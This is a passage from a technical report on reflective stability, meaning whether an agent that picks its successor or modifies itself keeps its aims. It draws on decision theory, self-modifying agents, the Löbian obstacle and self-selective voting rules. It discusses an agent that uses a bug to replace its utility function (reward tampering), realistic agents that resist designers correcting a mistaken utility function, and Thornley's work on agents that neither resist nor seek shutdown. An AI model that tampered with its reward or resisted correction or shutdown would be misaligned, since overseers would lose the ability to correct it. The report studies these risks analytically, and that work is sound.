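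Halpern and Koller call a translation faithful if one event includes another in the old description exactly when it does in the new one. Such a translation neither adds nor removes logical information. A procedure is representation-independent if it gives corresponding conclusions under every faithful translation.

They prove that any representation-independent procedure is "essentially entailment" for every objective knowledge base their theorem covers. An objective knowledge base lists only certainties, such as that every robin is a bird. "Essentially entailment" means that the procedure can't narrow the range of a probability further than logic does, except by excluding the endpoints. If the information does not settle whether an object is colourful, the procedure can conclude at most that the probability that it is colourful lies strictly between 0 and 1.

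Suppose a procedure with no information gives "colourful" a probability *p* strictly between 0 and 1. We can translate "colourful" as "red", so "red" must also get *p*, and by the same reasoning so must "blue" and "green". But we can also translate "colourful" as "red, blue or green", so that gets *p* too. If nothing has more than one of these colours, the probability of "red, blue or green" is also the sum of the three probabilities, 3*p*. Then 3*p* = *p*, so *p* must be 0, which contradicts the assumption that *p* is above 0.

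The theorem doesn't extend to information that is itself about probabilities. Halpern and Koller describe a strange but representation-independent procedure that, given only that some event has a probability of at least 1/4, concludes that the probability is at least 1/3, and otherwise follows logic. An earlier version of their paper made a broader claim that would have excluded this procedure, but the published version withdraws that claim. Halpern and Koller also prove that no representation-independent procedure can assume by default that unrelated matters, such as an object's colour and tomorrow's weather, are statistically independent.

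They still want to limit how much the choice of language can affect conclusions, because otherwise two agents with different sensors might disagree about the distance to a tree before either had observed anything. They propose requiring the same conclusions only under a chosen class of translations. For example, we might want a procedure to treat "colourful" and "red, blue or green" alike, without requiring it to behave the same when "red" is translated as "sparrow".

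How much we can conclude from a procedure depends on which translations must leave its verdict unchanged. Maximum entropy gives the same verdict after any translation that splits every possibility into the same number of parts, but not after one that splits "colourful" into three and leaves "colourless" whole. A procedure can give the same verdict under all faithful translations if it starts from every probability distribution that rules out no possibility in advance, but then we can conclude almost nothing from it.

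### Choosing the redescriptions and the sameness relation

A usable claim of stability must therefore list the admissible redescriptions in advance. For the paperclip factory, the list might include changes of unit, new names for the machines, and any reordering of the candidates. It would exclude "staclip", which covers staples made after lunch, because a customer who ordered paperclips won't accept staples.

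The claim also has to state its sameness relation, because the list of redescriptions does not determine it. Suppose a firm uses a program to plan its delivery rounds. For each round, the program compares ten routes and takes the quickest. Over 100 rounds, its routes average 50 minutes. It may hand over to either an exact copy of itself or a program that compares a thousand routes per round. The more thorough program would find a route ten minutes quicker in 30 of the rounds, which lowers the average to 47 minutes. The current program compares the expected driving times and hands over to the thorough one.

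Suppose first that a successor counts as like the program if it would choose the same route on every round. The copy meets this condition, unlike the thorough program. The program is therefore unstable, because it chose the thorough program when the copy was available.

Now suppose a successor counts as like the program if it picks the quicker of any two routes, given their driving times. Both candidates do this, so the program is stable. This relation concerns the program's aim, but it specifies what the successor must do with any pair of routes, so nobody can construct an aim afterwards to fit the program's behaviour.

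Both verdicts concern the same rewrite, and neither comes from a careless description. If we measure the driving times in seconds or rename the streets, the program still counts as unstable by its behaviour and stable by its aim. Representation-independence can rule out a sameness relation that depends on the choice of units, but it can't determine whether sameness should mean the same behaviour or the same aim.

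The verdicts can also be reversed. Suppose the only candidates are the copy and a table that lists the current route for each of the 100 rounds. Their driving times are equal, and the program breaks the tie by choosing the table, which uses less memory. The program is then stable in its behaviour, because the table behaves as the program did on those 100 rounds, but unstable in its aim, because the table cannot compare two routes.

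The choice of relation depends on what the claim is for. A firm that wants its drivers back sooner has reason to ask about the aim, because the thorough program serves that aim better and the table won't help when a road closes. A safety inspector who has approved the current routes one by one has reason to ask about the behaviour, because the thorough program would send vans along 30 routes the inspector has never checked.

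## Requiring the verdict to survive small changes in the options

Even with a fixed sameness relation and a fixed list of redescriptions, an agent can pass by luck. For example, a program might always hand over to the first candidate on its list of possible successors. If every such list in the test range starts with a copy of the program, the program always picks a successor like itself and counts as stable.

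We can exclude this kind of luck by requiring that if an agent keeps itself as it is in one situation, it must also do so in every situation that differs only slightly. The candidates might appear in a different order, or the list might gain or lose one. The probability of some outcome might shift a little, or a rival might become slightly more attractive. Unlike the redescriptions, these changes alter what the agent faces.

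### An agent that a penny can change

Consider a program that chooses as its successor whichever candidate comes with the most money, and keeps itself if several tie. It is otherwise indifferent between the candidates. In a thousand handovers, no candidate comes with any money, so they all tie and the program keeps itself every time. If the test range consists of those thousand menus, the program is stable under the general form. But if a rival then comes with one extra penny, the program hands over to it.

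A program with a higher threshold would keep its present aims unless offered at least £50. It makes the same thousand choices as the first program, so it gets the same verdict, although the two will soon behave differently outside the test range. This can happen without a bribe, since a rival that costs a penny less in electricity is enough.

Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) describes a similar fragility in AI agents that have no preference about when people shut them down. If such an agent's preferences have no gaps, it must rank the shorter and longer futures exactly equal for us to be sure that it will neither resist nor seek shutdown. Thornley calls this a knife edge, because slightly improving either future would make the agent prefer that future.

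Tie-breaks can also look like preferences. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when the information given doesn't settle which option someone prefers, language models almost never give the correct answer, "can't decide". They fall back on a lexicographic default, roughly dictionary order, even when the preferences are written out in ordinary language. A model that chose its successor this way might choose a different one if somebody relabelled the candidates.

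### Telling indifference from a gap

An agent might also keep itself because its preferences have a gap, like those of the curator with the two paintings. Philosophers use the small-improvement test to tell a gap from a tie. Take three options:

- *X*: keep the copy
- *Y*: hand over to a rival
- *Y*+: hand over to the same rival and receive a penny

Suppose the agent prefers neither *X* nor *Y*, but prefers *Y*+ to *Y*. If *X* and *Y* tie, the agent should also prefer *Y*+ to *X*, because it prefers *Y*+ to something exactly as good as *X*. If it doesn't, the agent has a gap between *X* and *Y* rather than a tie.

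Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, mostly avoid the word "indifferent" because people use it for both ties and gaps. In this report, it means only a tie.

The test shows a gap only if preference carries over from one member of a tied pair to the other, as Raleigh points out in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*. Someone who thinks there are no gaps can use the same three choices to conclude that preference doesn't carry over. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, had already worked out a theory in which indifference doesn't carry over, because people notice only differences above a certain size. For example, you can't taste any single grain of sugar added to your coffee, but you can taste a thousand.

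A verdict on stability often doesn't depend on whether an agent has a gap in its preferences or just can't notice a penny, because either agent may keep itself when the rival comes with a penny. Ignorance about the options matters more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* records the objection that some apparent gaps arise because people don't know enough to rank the options. An agent in that position may keep itself today and switch tomorrow, after reading the rival's specifications.

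An agent with a gap in its preferences can still fail, because it has to pick something. Thornley says that an agent lacks a preference between two options when it would choose between them at random. An agent that picks its successor at random fails the general form even if the options don't change. On other accounts, an agent without a preference sticks with the status quo, so it passes if keeping its copy counts as the status quo. Thornley objects that some sets of options have no obvious status quo. A retiring director's shortlist may be one of them, since the director can't stay.

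Gaps also differ in how large a change they survive. In Thornley's example, you might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, with or without chocolate chips in the mint, but prefer the pistachio if the mint had raisins. An agent with this kind of gap passes only when the improvement is small enough. Thornley proposes training AI agents to have gaps that no improvement can close whenever they compare two possible "lives" of different lengths. Philosophers dispute whether an agent with gaps can be rational, but such an agent can pass a test that the penny program fails.

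### When rejected options affect the choice

An agent's choice can depend on an option it doesn't choose. The contraction condition, associated with Sen, limits this by requiring an agent that picks an option from a menu to still pick it after options it turned down are removed. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) gives the example of a diner who chooses apple pie over brownies, but chooses the brownies on hearing that there is also crème caramel. An agent that treated a copy of itself the way the diner treats the brownies would keep itself only while a candidate it didn't want was also available.

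Sen argued that reasonable people sometimes violate the condition. His examples have different consequences for a verdict on successors.

In one example, a dinner guest politely declines the last apple in the basket but would take an apple if there were two. A director might similarly think it improper to appoint the only protégé on a shortlist but proper to appoint one of two. If one protégé withdraws, the director appoints an outsider. This may be admirable, but the claim that the director always appoints a like-minded successor is false for shortlists with a single protégé. The norm explains why the claim fails but doesn't make it true, and an accurate claim would exclude those shortlists from the test range.

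Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, show how to state such a norm separately. They write the norm as a list of pairs, each made up of a menu and an option that the norm forbids choosing from that menu. The chosen option then only has to be at least as good as the permitted options. They allow any list that leaves something to choose from each menu. That generality suits their purpose, but a claim of stability can rely on such a norm only if someone states it before seeing what the agent picks.

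In another of Sen's examples, you accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because you learn something about the household from the extra option. Similarly, suppose a firm's program would replace itself with a supplier's upgrade, but keeps itself when the same supplier also offers a program that steals customer data. Strictly, the program violates the contraction condition, because it switches to the upgrade when the data-stealing program is removed from the options. But that change is not small, since it also removes evidence against the upgrade. For a fair test, we would give the program that evidence first and then add or remove the offer.

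Sen's modest guest takes a piece of cake only if it is not the largest available. Suppose a program similarly always chooses the second most powerful candidate, and its copy is second of three. If the most powerful candidate withdraws, the copy becomes first and the program picks the weakest candidate instead, even though the withdrawal provided no information about the other two. If the weakest candidate is unlike the program in the stated respect, this is a failure, and the earlier choice of the copy depended on which other candidates were available.

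### Stability with a tolerance

To define "slightly different" exactly, let *D*(*M*, *M*′) be the distance between two menus and *d* be the tolerance. As before, *c* is the choice rule, *T* is the test range, and *s* ~ *A* means *s* is like *A*.

*A* is stable with tolerance *d* if *c*(*M*′) ~ *A* for every menu *M*′ that contains some *s* ~ *A* and has *D*(*M*, *M*′) ≤ *d* for some *M* in *T*.

This is the general form with a wider test range, since it also covers the neighbours of every menu in *T*. If two menus offer the same candidates, *D* can be the largest change in what comes with any one of them. Menus that differ only in order are then at distance 0, so the program that always picks the first candidate fails at any tolerance. Removing a rejected rival can also count as distance 0 if we accept the contraction condition and the removal carries no information. Additions need a limit,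 because a new candidate could come with a billion paperclips. We might allow a new candidate only if it is within *d* of a rival already on the menu.

An agent's margin is the largest tolerance at which it passes. If we measure distance in money and change only the rivals' payments, the penny program has a margin of 0 and the loyal program keeps itself against anything below £50. A margin is more useful than a verdict alone, because a firm that expects rivals to be a few pounds cheaper can compare that amount with the margin.

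The theorem in *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* needs no separate tolerance, because it requires stability in every succession setup of a certain kind, including those that differ slightly. But in these setups, a successor affects the outcome only through what it does in the situation it later faces, and its identity doesn't change the probability of facing each situation. This excludes the penny payments used here, which are attached to the appointment itself. An agent can therefore be stable in every one of those setups and still sell its position for a penny in a setup where someone offers one.

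### Measuring distance without utility

With a utility function, we could call a change small if it hardly altered an option's expected utility. Without one, we have to measure the change in probabilities, resources or behaviour, and a change that is small by one of these measures can be large by another.

The total variation distance between two lotteries is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If a rival's only possible outcomes are success and failure, and the chance of success rises from 60% to 61%, the distance between the old and new lotteries is 0.01. Gibbs and Su (2002) explain in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* that this definition doesn't require any distance between the outcomes themselves.

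This distance seems ideal for an agent without a utility function, but it gives an odd result for the penny. If a rival is certain to bring an extra penny, the lotteries with and without the penny share no outcomes, so the distance between them is 1, the maximum. A test with a tolerance of 0.01 would therefore exclude the penny. We could treat outcomes that differ only by a penny as the same, but then adding pennies one by one would make a million pounds count as no change either.

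The Wasserstein distance avoids this by using a distance between outcomes. If each lottery is a pile of probability, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. With outcomes measured in pounds, a sure penny is 0.01 from a sure nothing. *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems* (2024) notes that total variation is the special case in which all distinct outcomes are equally far apart. So total variation also assumes a distance between outcomes, one that puts a penny and a fortune equally far from nothing.

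One of Gibbs and Su's examples shows how much such measures can differ. A lottery gives the number *n* with probability 1/*n* and 0 otherwise. If *n* is a million and the numbers are pounds, this is a one-in-a-million chance of £1 million. As *n* grows, the lottery becomes almost certain to give 0, and its total variation distance from a sure 0 approaches 0. The Wasserstein distance is always 1, because it multiplies the probability that has to be moved, 1/*n*, by the distance it has to be moved, *n*.

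| Measure | A sure extra penny | A one-in-a-million chance of £1 million | What someone must settle first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1 (the maximum) | 0.000001 | Which outcomes count as different |
| Wasserstein, in pounds | 0.01 | 1 | Which resource to use |
| Difference in the successor's behaviour | 0 | 0 | Which situations to compare, and what counts as disagreement |

We can use a resource such as money, time or electricity in the penny case, but only if the agent cares about it. An agent that ignores money has an unlimited margin in pounds, but might still abandon its aims for a single paperclip. We can check whether the agent cares about money by letting it choose between the same rival with and without the penny. If it doesn't reliably take the penny, we can't use pennies to measure how firmly it resists changing itself.

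Behaviour is the hardest to measure. Computer scientists call two states of a system bisimilar if they bring the same reward and lead, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) notes that this all-or-nothing relation is not robust to small changes in the system, so researchers instead measure the distance between states. The usual distances compare rewards, which brings back something close to a utility function. But *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation* (2022) gives a version that also works with a distance between actions.

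Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, apply the idea to agents built on language models. They run an agent twice from the same point and compare its actions turn by turn. Two actions score 0 if each implies the other, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. They then add up the scores, giving later turns less weight.

On this measure, an agent's distance from itself can be greater than zero. Suppose that on every turn an agent chooses at random between two contradictory actions, so that two runs disagree half the time. If each turn counts for 10% less than the one before, the expected distance between the runs is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, out of a possible 10. With a tolerance of 3, even an unmodified copy of the agent would be too far away to count as a small change. Training can reduce this distance. When Abichandani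 and colleagues used their measure as a training signal, the agents' progress on tasks varied less between runs in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark.

Behavioural distance is useful when the rival itself changes slightly, for example after a little more training. It can't set a limit on bribes, because a payment of any size adds no distance if it doesn't change the rival's conduct. Using it to loosen the sameness relation is also risky. If a successor counts as the same as the agent whenever it decides at least 99% of cases the same way, a hundred handovers can each pass and still produce a program that agrees with the original on no cases.

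A claim can state more than one margin. For example, a firm might say that its program keeps its aim despite savings of up to £50 and shifts of up to two percentage points in any rival's chance of success. Anyone could then check each figure separately.

But a program can pass by a large margin without having firm aims. One that always chooses a copy of itself, if there is one, passes at every tolerance and under every measure. Without comparing the two, it would choose the copy over a version of itself with one fault repaired.

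## Requiring the agent to reject some successors it could have

We can't infer a program's aims from the fact that it always chooses an exact copy of itself as its successor, since a paperclip maker and a staple maker could both follow that rule. The rule also doesn't determine what either would choose if no copy were available.

We can exclude such programs by also requiring the agent to reject some of the successors it could actually choose, and to reject them because of what they would do. To check the reason, we can swap what two candidates would do while keeping their names and positions the same. Suppose a program picks candidate 1, which would make paperclips, over candidate 2, which would make staples. If candidate 2 would instead make paperclips and candidate 1 staples, the program should pick candidate 2.

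An agent that approves everything fails, because the swap makes no difference to it. An agent that refuses every change also fails, because it objects to a faster program that makes the same paperclips as much as to one that makes staples. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* considers building in this refusal with a utility function that punishes every self-modification. The paper advises against it because some modifications help, for example by saving computing time, and it may be hard to write a utility function that allows only those.

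The words "could actually choose" also matter, because a program without permission to edit its own file leaves itself unchanged every night without rejecting any successor.

### How often chance would give the same result

An agent that picks at random among *n* successors, *k* of which are like it, picks one like itself with probability *k*/*n*. The director's three candidates are all like-minded, so there the probability is 1. A very coarse sameness relation also pushes *k* towards *n*, because it counts more of the successors as like the agent.

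Repeated choices are more informative. If each menu has four candidates and one is like the agent, a random agent passes ten menus in a row with probability (1/4)^10, or about one in a million. With two candidates per menu, the probability is 1 in 1,024, so someone who tests a thousand random programs should expect about one to pass. The baseline also helps interpret language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Hao and Ho's experiment offered three answers, so random answering would have chosen continuation a third of the time. The 4% before training was therefore well below chance, and the 48% afterwards was only moderately above it.

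The baseline depends on how we count the candidates. If a menu offers a copy and a staple maker, a random agent picks the copy half the time. Listing the staple maker three times under different names lowers that to a quarter, although the agent faces the same real choice. The test should therefore count candidates that behave the same way as one candidate.

Beating chance on every menu doesn't show why the agent chose as it did. The program that always picks its exact copy beats chance on every menu that has a copy and a rival, so we still need the swap.

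### Measures of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also compares an agent with chance. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better a system's behaviour can be predicted from a given goal than by guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, on the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. To predict it, we consider every level of skill at getting cheese, and for each level take the most random behaviour that achieves it. The best of these predictions is "towards the cheese with probability 0.8". Its average log-probability is

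0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50,

while a coin toss scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

We can apply the same calculation to successors. If a program repeatedly chooses between a paperclip maker and a staple maker, and picks the paperclip maker 80% of the time, it scores 0.19 for paperclips. If both candidates would make the same number of paperclips, it scores 0 however it chooses, because the measure is zero for any goal the system cannot affect. This matches the condition that the agent must have had a real alternative.

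The score also falls when success gets easier. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where an agent must reach a target while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four along each edge, the best policy's score for reaching it fell, because more policies would have done well by accident.

However, a high score does not show that an agent keeps its aims. An agent that always picks the successor making the fewest paperclips scores as high for paperclips as one that always picks the successor making the most, because both are equally predictable. And if the goal may be any function of the system's own acts, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score, which brings back the tailor-made utility function. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals only over chosen variables, such as where the mouse ends up, and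 leaving out the acts. This still doesn't exclude the agent that switches at noon, because a factory's hourly output is an effect rather than an act, and "paperclips in the morning, staples in the afternoon" predicts it perfectly.

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) instead measure how much more likely a policy is to come from drawing a goal at random and finding a nearly optimal policy for it than from drawing a policy at random. In small artificial worlds with ten states and four actions, the best clue to how a policy was drawn was whether it stayed put, which random policies did more often. This measure helps show whether a system pursues a goal, but an agent and its successor could both score highly while pursuing different goals.

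Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that behavioural definitions of this kind are too permissive unless qualified. If there is no cheese in the grid, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one seeking it. They acknowledge that the measure gives this mouse 0, but reply that no behaviour could then score higher, so all behaviours count as equally directed towards cheese. They are right, but for a claim about stability, a tie at 0 means only that the test provided no evidence.

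They also imagine a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, and argue that the verdict depends on how someone models the case. But if a fixed utility function gives every path the same value, the score is 0 under any model, because the most random behaviour with that value is a coin toss, which predicts no better than chance. The score can rise above 0 only if the utility function can give different values to different routes into the hole.

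Their objection about the detail of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, and may want to eat it now or keep it for tomorrow. Similarly, a program that always prefers successors that make paperclips to successors that punch staples from sheet metal might care about paperclips or about bent wire in general. We can find out which only by giving it a menu that separates the two aims, such as one that includes a maker of coat hangers. A claim of stability should therefore cover only the differences between candidates that the agent actually had to choose between.

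### Three ways of valuing the future

Whether an agent turns down a bad successor depends partly on how it values the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* compares three ways of doing this, in a model where the agent can replace its own policy or utility function at any step. In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

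Suppose the agent would win 60% of its games if it stayed as it is. After the change it would have no reason to look for good moves, and would win 5%. The three kinds of agent then value the options as follows, per game:

| Agent | Utility function it uses | Whose moves it predicts | Value of staying | Value of changing | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Either | 0.6 | 1 | Seeks the change |
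| Ignorant | Its current one | Its current self's | 0.6 | 0.6 | Tolerates the change |
| Realistic | Its current one | The changed agent's | 0.6 | 0.05 | Avoids the change |

In general, each agent at step *t* maximises the expected value of

Σ γ^(*k*−*t*) *u*(*h*ₖ), summed over every step *k* from *t* onwards.

Here *h*ₖ is the history up to step *k*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The hedonistic agent replaces *u* with whatever utility function it will have after step *k*. The other two keep the *u* they have at step *t*. The ignorant agent calculates the expectation as if its present policy will always be in charge, so it assigns the same value to two plans that differ only in a self-modification, and may therefore damage itself by accident.

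The ignorant agent meets the weak standard of approval because it never prefers to modify itself, but it would accept almost any successor. An earlier theorem by Bill Hibbard had shown only that some optimal policy makes no modifications, which is true of ignorant agents too. Everitt and colleagues prove the stronger result that a realistic agent, however it breaks ties, picks only successors that also act optimally by its original utility function. It can accept a faster program with the same aim, and it rejects others because of how they would act, as the rejection requirement demands. The guarantee covers only histories that actually arise, so a successor may still contain instructions to act badly in a situation it will never reach.

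This kind of rejection has drawbacks. If the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If the agent learns its values by changing its utility function, it will want to become an agent that no longer learns them. If trying unfamiliar acts to learn about the world lowers its expected utility, it may also stop doing that.

The theorem assumes that the agent always finds the best option. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies agents that may choose any option within a small amount ε of the best. After *t* steps of possible self-modification, such an agent may have lost ε/γ^(*t*−1) of the value it could still obtain, or all of that value if it is less than ε/γ^(*t*−1).

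Suppose each step is worth at most 1 and γ is 0.9, so the whole future is worth at most 10. With ε = 0.01, the possible loss grows to about 0.1 by step 23 and to all remaining value by step 67. At the start, the agent gives step 67 a weight of about one thousandth. Even a total loss from then on looks smaller than 0.01, so the agent may accept a successor that will cause it. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will deteriorate this much. They also found that slightly wrong beliefs, values or discount rates don't cause a growing loss if the agent otherwise chooses perfectly.

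### An agent that must prove its successor safe

An agent can also reject too many successors. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an agent that cannot approve even a copy of itself, because it requires a mathematical proof that its successor is sound. They called this problem the Löbian obstacle. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, such an agent can trust later agents only if it has a formal proof that whatever they conclude will be true.

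The argument goes as follows, where *T* is the agent's system of axioms and rules of proof:

1. The agent performs an act only if it has proved in *T* that the act is safe.
2. A possible successor reasons in *T* too, and follows the same rule.
3. Before building the successor, the agent must prove in *T* that everything the successor does will be safe.
4. It can't check the successor's acts one by one, because the successor will face situations that nobody can foresee. It knows only that the successor will have a proof in *T* for each act.
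5. So for every act *b*, the agent needs *T* to prove: "if *T* proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe."

The last step fails because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any system that can express basic arithmetic and reason about its own proofs. If such a system *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ" for some statement φ, it also proves φ. An agent that could take step 5 for every act could therefore prove that every act is safe, including the disastrous ones.

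Löb's proof uses a self-referential sentence ψ, which says "if *T* proves ψ, then φ". The proof assumes that *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ". The following argument can be carried out inside *T*. If *T* proves ψ, it also proves that it proves ψ, because a proof can be checked mechanically. Together these give a proof of φ in *T*, and by the assumption φ is then true. So *T* proves that if *T* proves ψ, then φ. This statement is ψ itself, so *T* proves ψ. *T* therefore also proves that it proves ψ, and φ follows.

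The agent can still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ with the added assumption that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ add the same assumption about *T*₁, and so on. An agent using *T*₃ can trust a successor using *T*₂, which can trust one using *T*₁, which can trust one using *T*₀. The agent using *T*₀ cannot trust a successor that also uses *T*₀, so the chain ends after three handovers.

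Under the general form, the original agent is unstable whenever a copy of it is available, even though the copy would act exactly as the agent does. The agent rejects the copy because of what it cannot prove about the copy, and it rejects a dangerous program for the same reason.

Demski and colleagues credit Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can hand over to a copy that it considers very likely, but not certain, to be safe if the alternatives look worse. Armstrong did not prove that these agents do preserve themselves, but Demski and colleagues sketch results to that effect for expected utility maximisers.

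### Voting rules that choose themselves

A club that makes decisions by vote can also vote on which voting rule to use. Its current voting rule is then the choice rule, and the voting rules on the ballot are the possible successors. The members have preferences, but the rule needs no utility function.

Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, asked which voting rules would choose themselves. Voters rank the rules by their results, so someone who prefers tea to coffee prefers a rule that would choose tea. A rule is universally self-selective if it picks itself from every finite set of rules that includes it, whatever the voters' preferences. Voters are indifferent between rules that would give the same result, and the rule only has to pick itself under some way of breaking those ties. Koray and Slinko (2006), in *Self-Selective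 Social Choice Functions*, point out that requiring it to pick itself under every way of breaking them would be useless. If all the rules gave the same result, the ties could be broken to produce any ballots, so the rule would have to pick itself however people voted.

Consider five members choosing between four venues, *W*, *X*, *Y* and *Z*. Hermida-Rivera and Kerman (2025), in *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules*, use these preferences:

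- three members: *X*, then *Y*, then *Z*, then *W*
- two members: *Y*, then *Z*, then *W*, then *X*

Under plurality, *X* wins because it has the most first places. The Borda rule gives a venue 4 points for each first place, 3 for each second, 2 for each third and 1 for each last. *Y* gets 17 points and *X* gets 14, so *Y* wins.

Suppose the club uses the Borda rule and votes on whether to replace it with plurality. Three members prefer *X* to *Y*, so they vote for plurality. With two options, the majority's choice wins under the Borda rule, so the club adopts plurality. A vote held under plurality can also replace plurality. Hermida-Rivera and Kerman give other preferences for the same five members, under which *X* wins the plurality vote with two first places, although three members prefer *Y*, the Borda winner. Those three then vote to replace plurality with the Borda rule.

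With the original preferences, the verdict on the Borda rule depends on which rivals the club permits:

| Permitted rivals | What they would choose | What the Borda rule picks |
|---|---|---|
| One point for each member's top two venues | *Y* | Itself, if ties go its way |
| Plurality | *X* | Plurality |
| Plurality, "the first member's third choice" and "the first member's last choice" | *X*, *Z* and *W* | Itself |

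When the only rival would also choose *Y*, the members have no reason to prefer either rule, so the Borda rule's survival doesn't show that it is stable. When there is exactly one rule for each venue, the ballots over rules are the ballots over venues with the names changed. The Borda rule gets 17 points and plurality 14, so the Borda rule picks itself. But plurality would also pick itself from the same list, and so would any rule that ignores the names of the options. Koray and Slinko give a larger example with 19 voters and four options, in which four well-known rules each choose a different option and each rule picks itself.

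At the other extreme, the club could permit every rule that ignores the options' names. Koray proved that among those that also pick any option everyone ranks first, the universally self-selective rules are exactly the dictatorships, which always give one particular member their first choice. A dictatorship passes because no rule gives the dictator a better result. Koray and Slinko note that without the condition about unanimous first choices, a rule that always picks one member's last choice also passes, because that member ranks it below all the other rules and so it picks itself.

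Permitting so many rivals is demanding because every venue has a rival that would choose it. Suppose a rule picks *X* from the full list. When the members use it to decide between itself and a rival that would choose *Y*, they are choosing between *X* and *Y*. For the rule to be kept, it must also pick *X* when only *X* and *Y* are on the ballot. The other venues therefore can't affect which of the two wins, and Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship can meet this condition and the others.

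Majority voting, for example, fails when preferences form a circle, as they did for the three criteria of pay, prestige and location. If each criterion were a voter, two of the three would prefer some other option to whichever one won, and they would vote for a rule that chose that option. Hermida-Rivera and Kerman prove that exactly the same rules pass even if the club considers only one rival rule at a time.

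Koray and Slinko consider the unrestricted test too strong to be useful, since a rule must defeat even rivals that no society would consider. They therefore limit the rivals to efficient rules, which never choose an option if everyone prefers some other one. With at least three voters, the only efficient rules that pass are dictatorships and rules that pick the option one particular member likes least among the efficient options. They say the second kind depends on everyone's opinion and gives nobody an unfair advantage, but few clubs would adopt it. They also mention that some people oppose dictatorship even when it would benefit them, which is an objection to judging rules only by their results.

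Limiting the members' preferences works better than limiting the rivals. Suppose those preferences always produce a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others in a majority vote. Hermida-Rivera and Kerman prove that among rules that treat all members alike, treat all options alike and respect unanimous first choices, only the one that picks the Condorcet winner is self-selective. If a rival would choose anything else, a majority prefers the Condorcet winner and so votes against the rival. This rule meets the rejection requirement because it rejects rivals for what they would choose, and it has neither a dictator nor a utility function of its own.

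### Rules that survive a vote to change them

*Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson, 2004) requires only that a voting rule survive as the status quo, which is less demanding than requiring it to select itself from a list. In the model, a group votes on whether to make some change, and its rule is the number of votes *s* that a change requires. A rule is self-stable if, for every other rule *s*′, fewer than *s* members prefer *s*′ to *s*.

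Members choose the rule before they know what they will want. Each knows only the probability that they will favour a change when one comes up, and wants the rule that gives the best chance of getting their way. Consider a committee of five. Three members have a 1/2 probability of favouring a change, a fourth has 1/3 and a fifth has 1/5. Barberà and Jackson's formula gives these chances of getting their way:

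| Votes needed for a change | Each of the three members | Fourth member | Fifth member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.7% | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| 2 | 68.3% | 58.3% | 48.3% |
| 3 | 67.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| 4 | 56.7% | 71.7% | 81.7% |
| 5 | 50.8% | 67.5% | 80.8% |

No rule is self-stable here. If a change needs five votes, all five members would rather it needed four. If it needs four, everyone but the fifth member prefers three, and their four votes are enough to adopt it. If it needs three, the first three members prefer two and can adopt it. If it needs two, the fourth and fifth members prefer three and can switch back. If it needs only one, all five members prefer two.

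The committee can escape this by using a different rule for changing the rules. Suppose ordinary changes need three votes and a change of voting rule needs four. Only three members want the two-vote rule, and only the fifth member wants a stricter one, so neither change gets the four votes it needs. Barberà and Jackson prove that a self-stable pair of this kind always exists, though not every pair is self-stable.

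California had an unstable arrangement until 2000. Local school bonds needed two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority of the state's voters could change that requirement. That year, 53.4% voted to lower it to 55%.

The result also depends on which rival rules are permitted. If the committee kept a single rule for all its decisions but allowed only proposals for stricter ones, the three-vote rule would pass, because only the fifth member wants a stricter rule. If members could also propose the two-vote rule, which three of them want, the three-vote rule would fail.

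## A theorem in which stability forces expected utility maximisation

When a club allows every rival voting rule, almost no rule except dictatorship survives. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* proves a comparable result for a single agent that chooses among lotteries. If the agent must keep its own behaviour whatever rival successor is available, it must be an expected utility maximiser. Neither of the theorem's two assumptions involves utility or preferences.

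### The two assumptions

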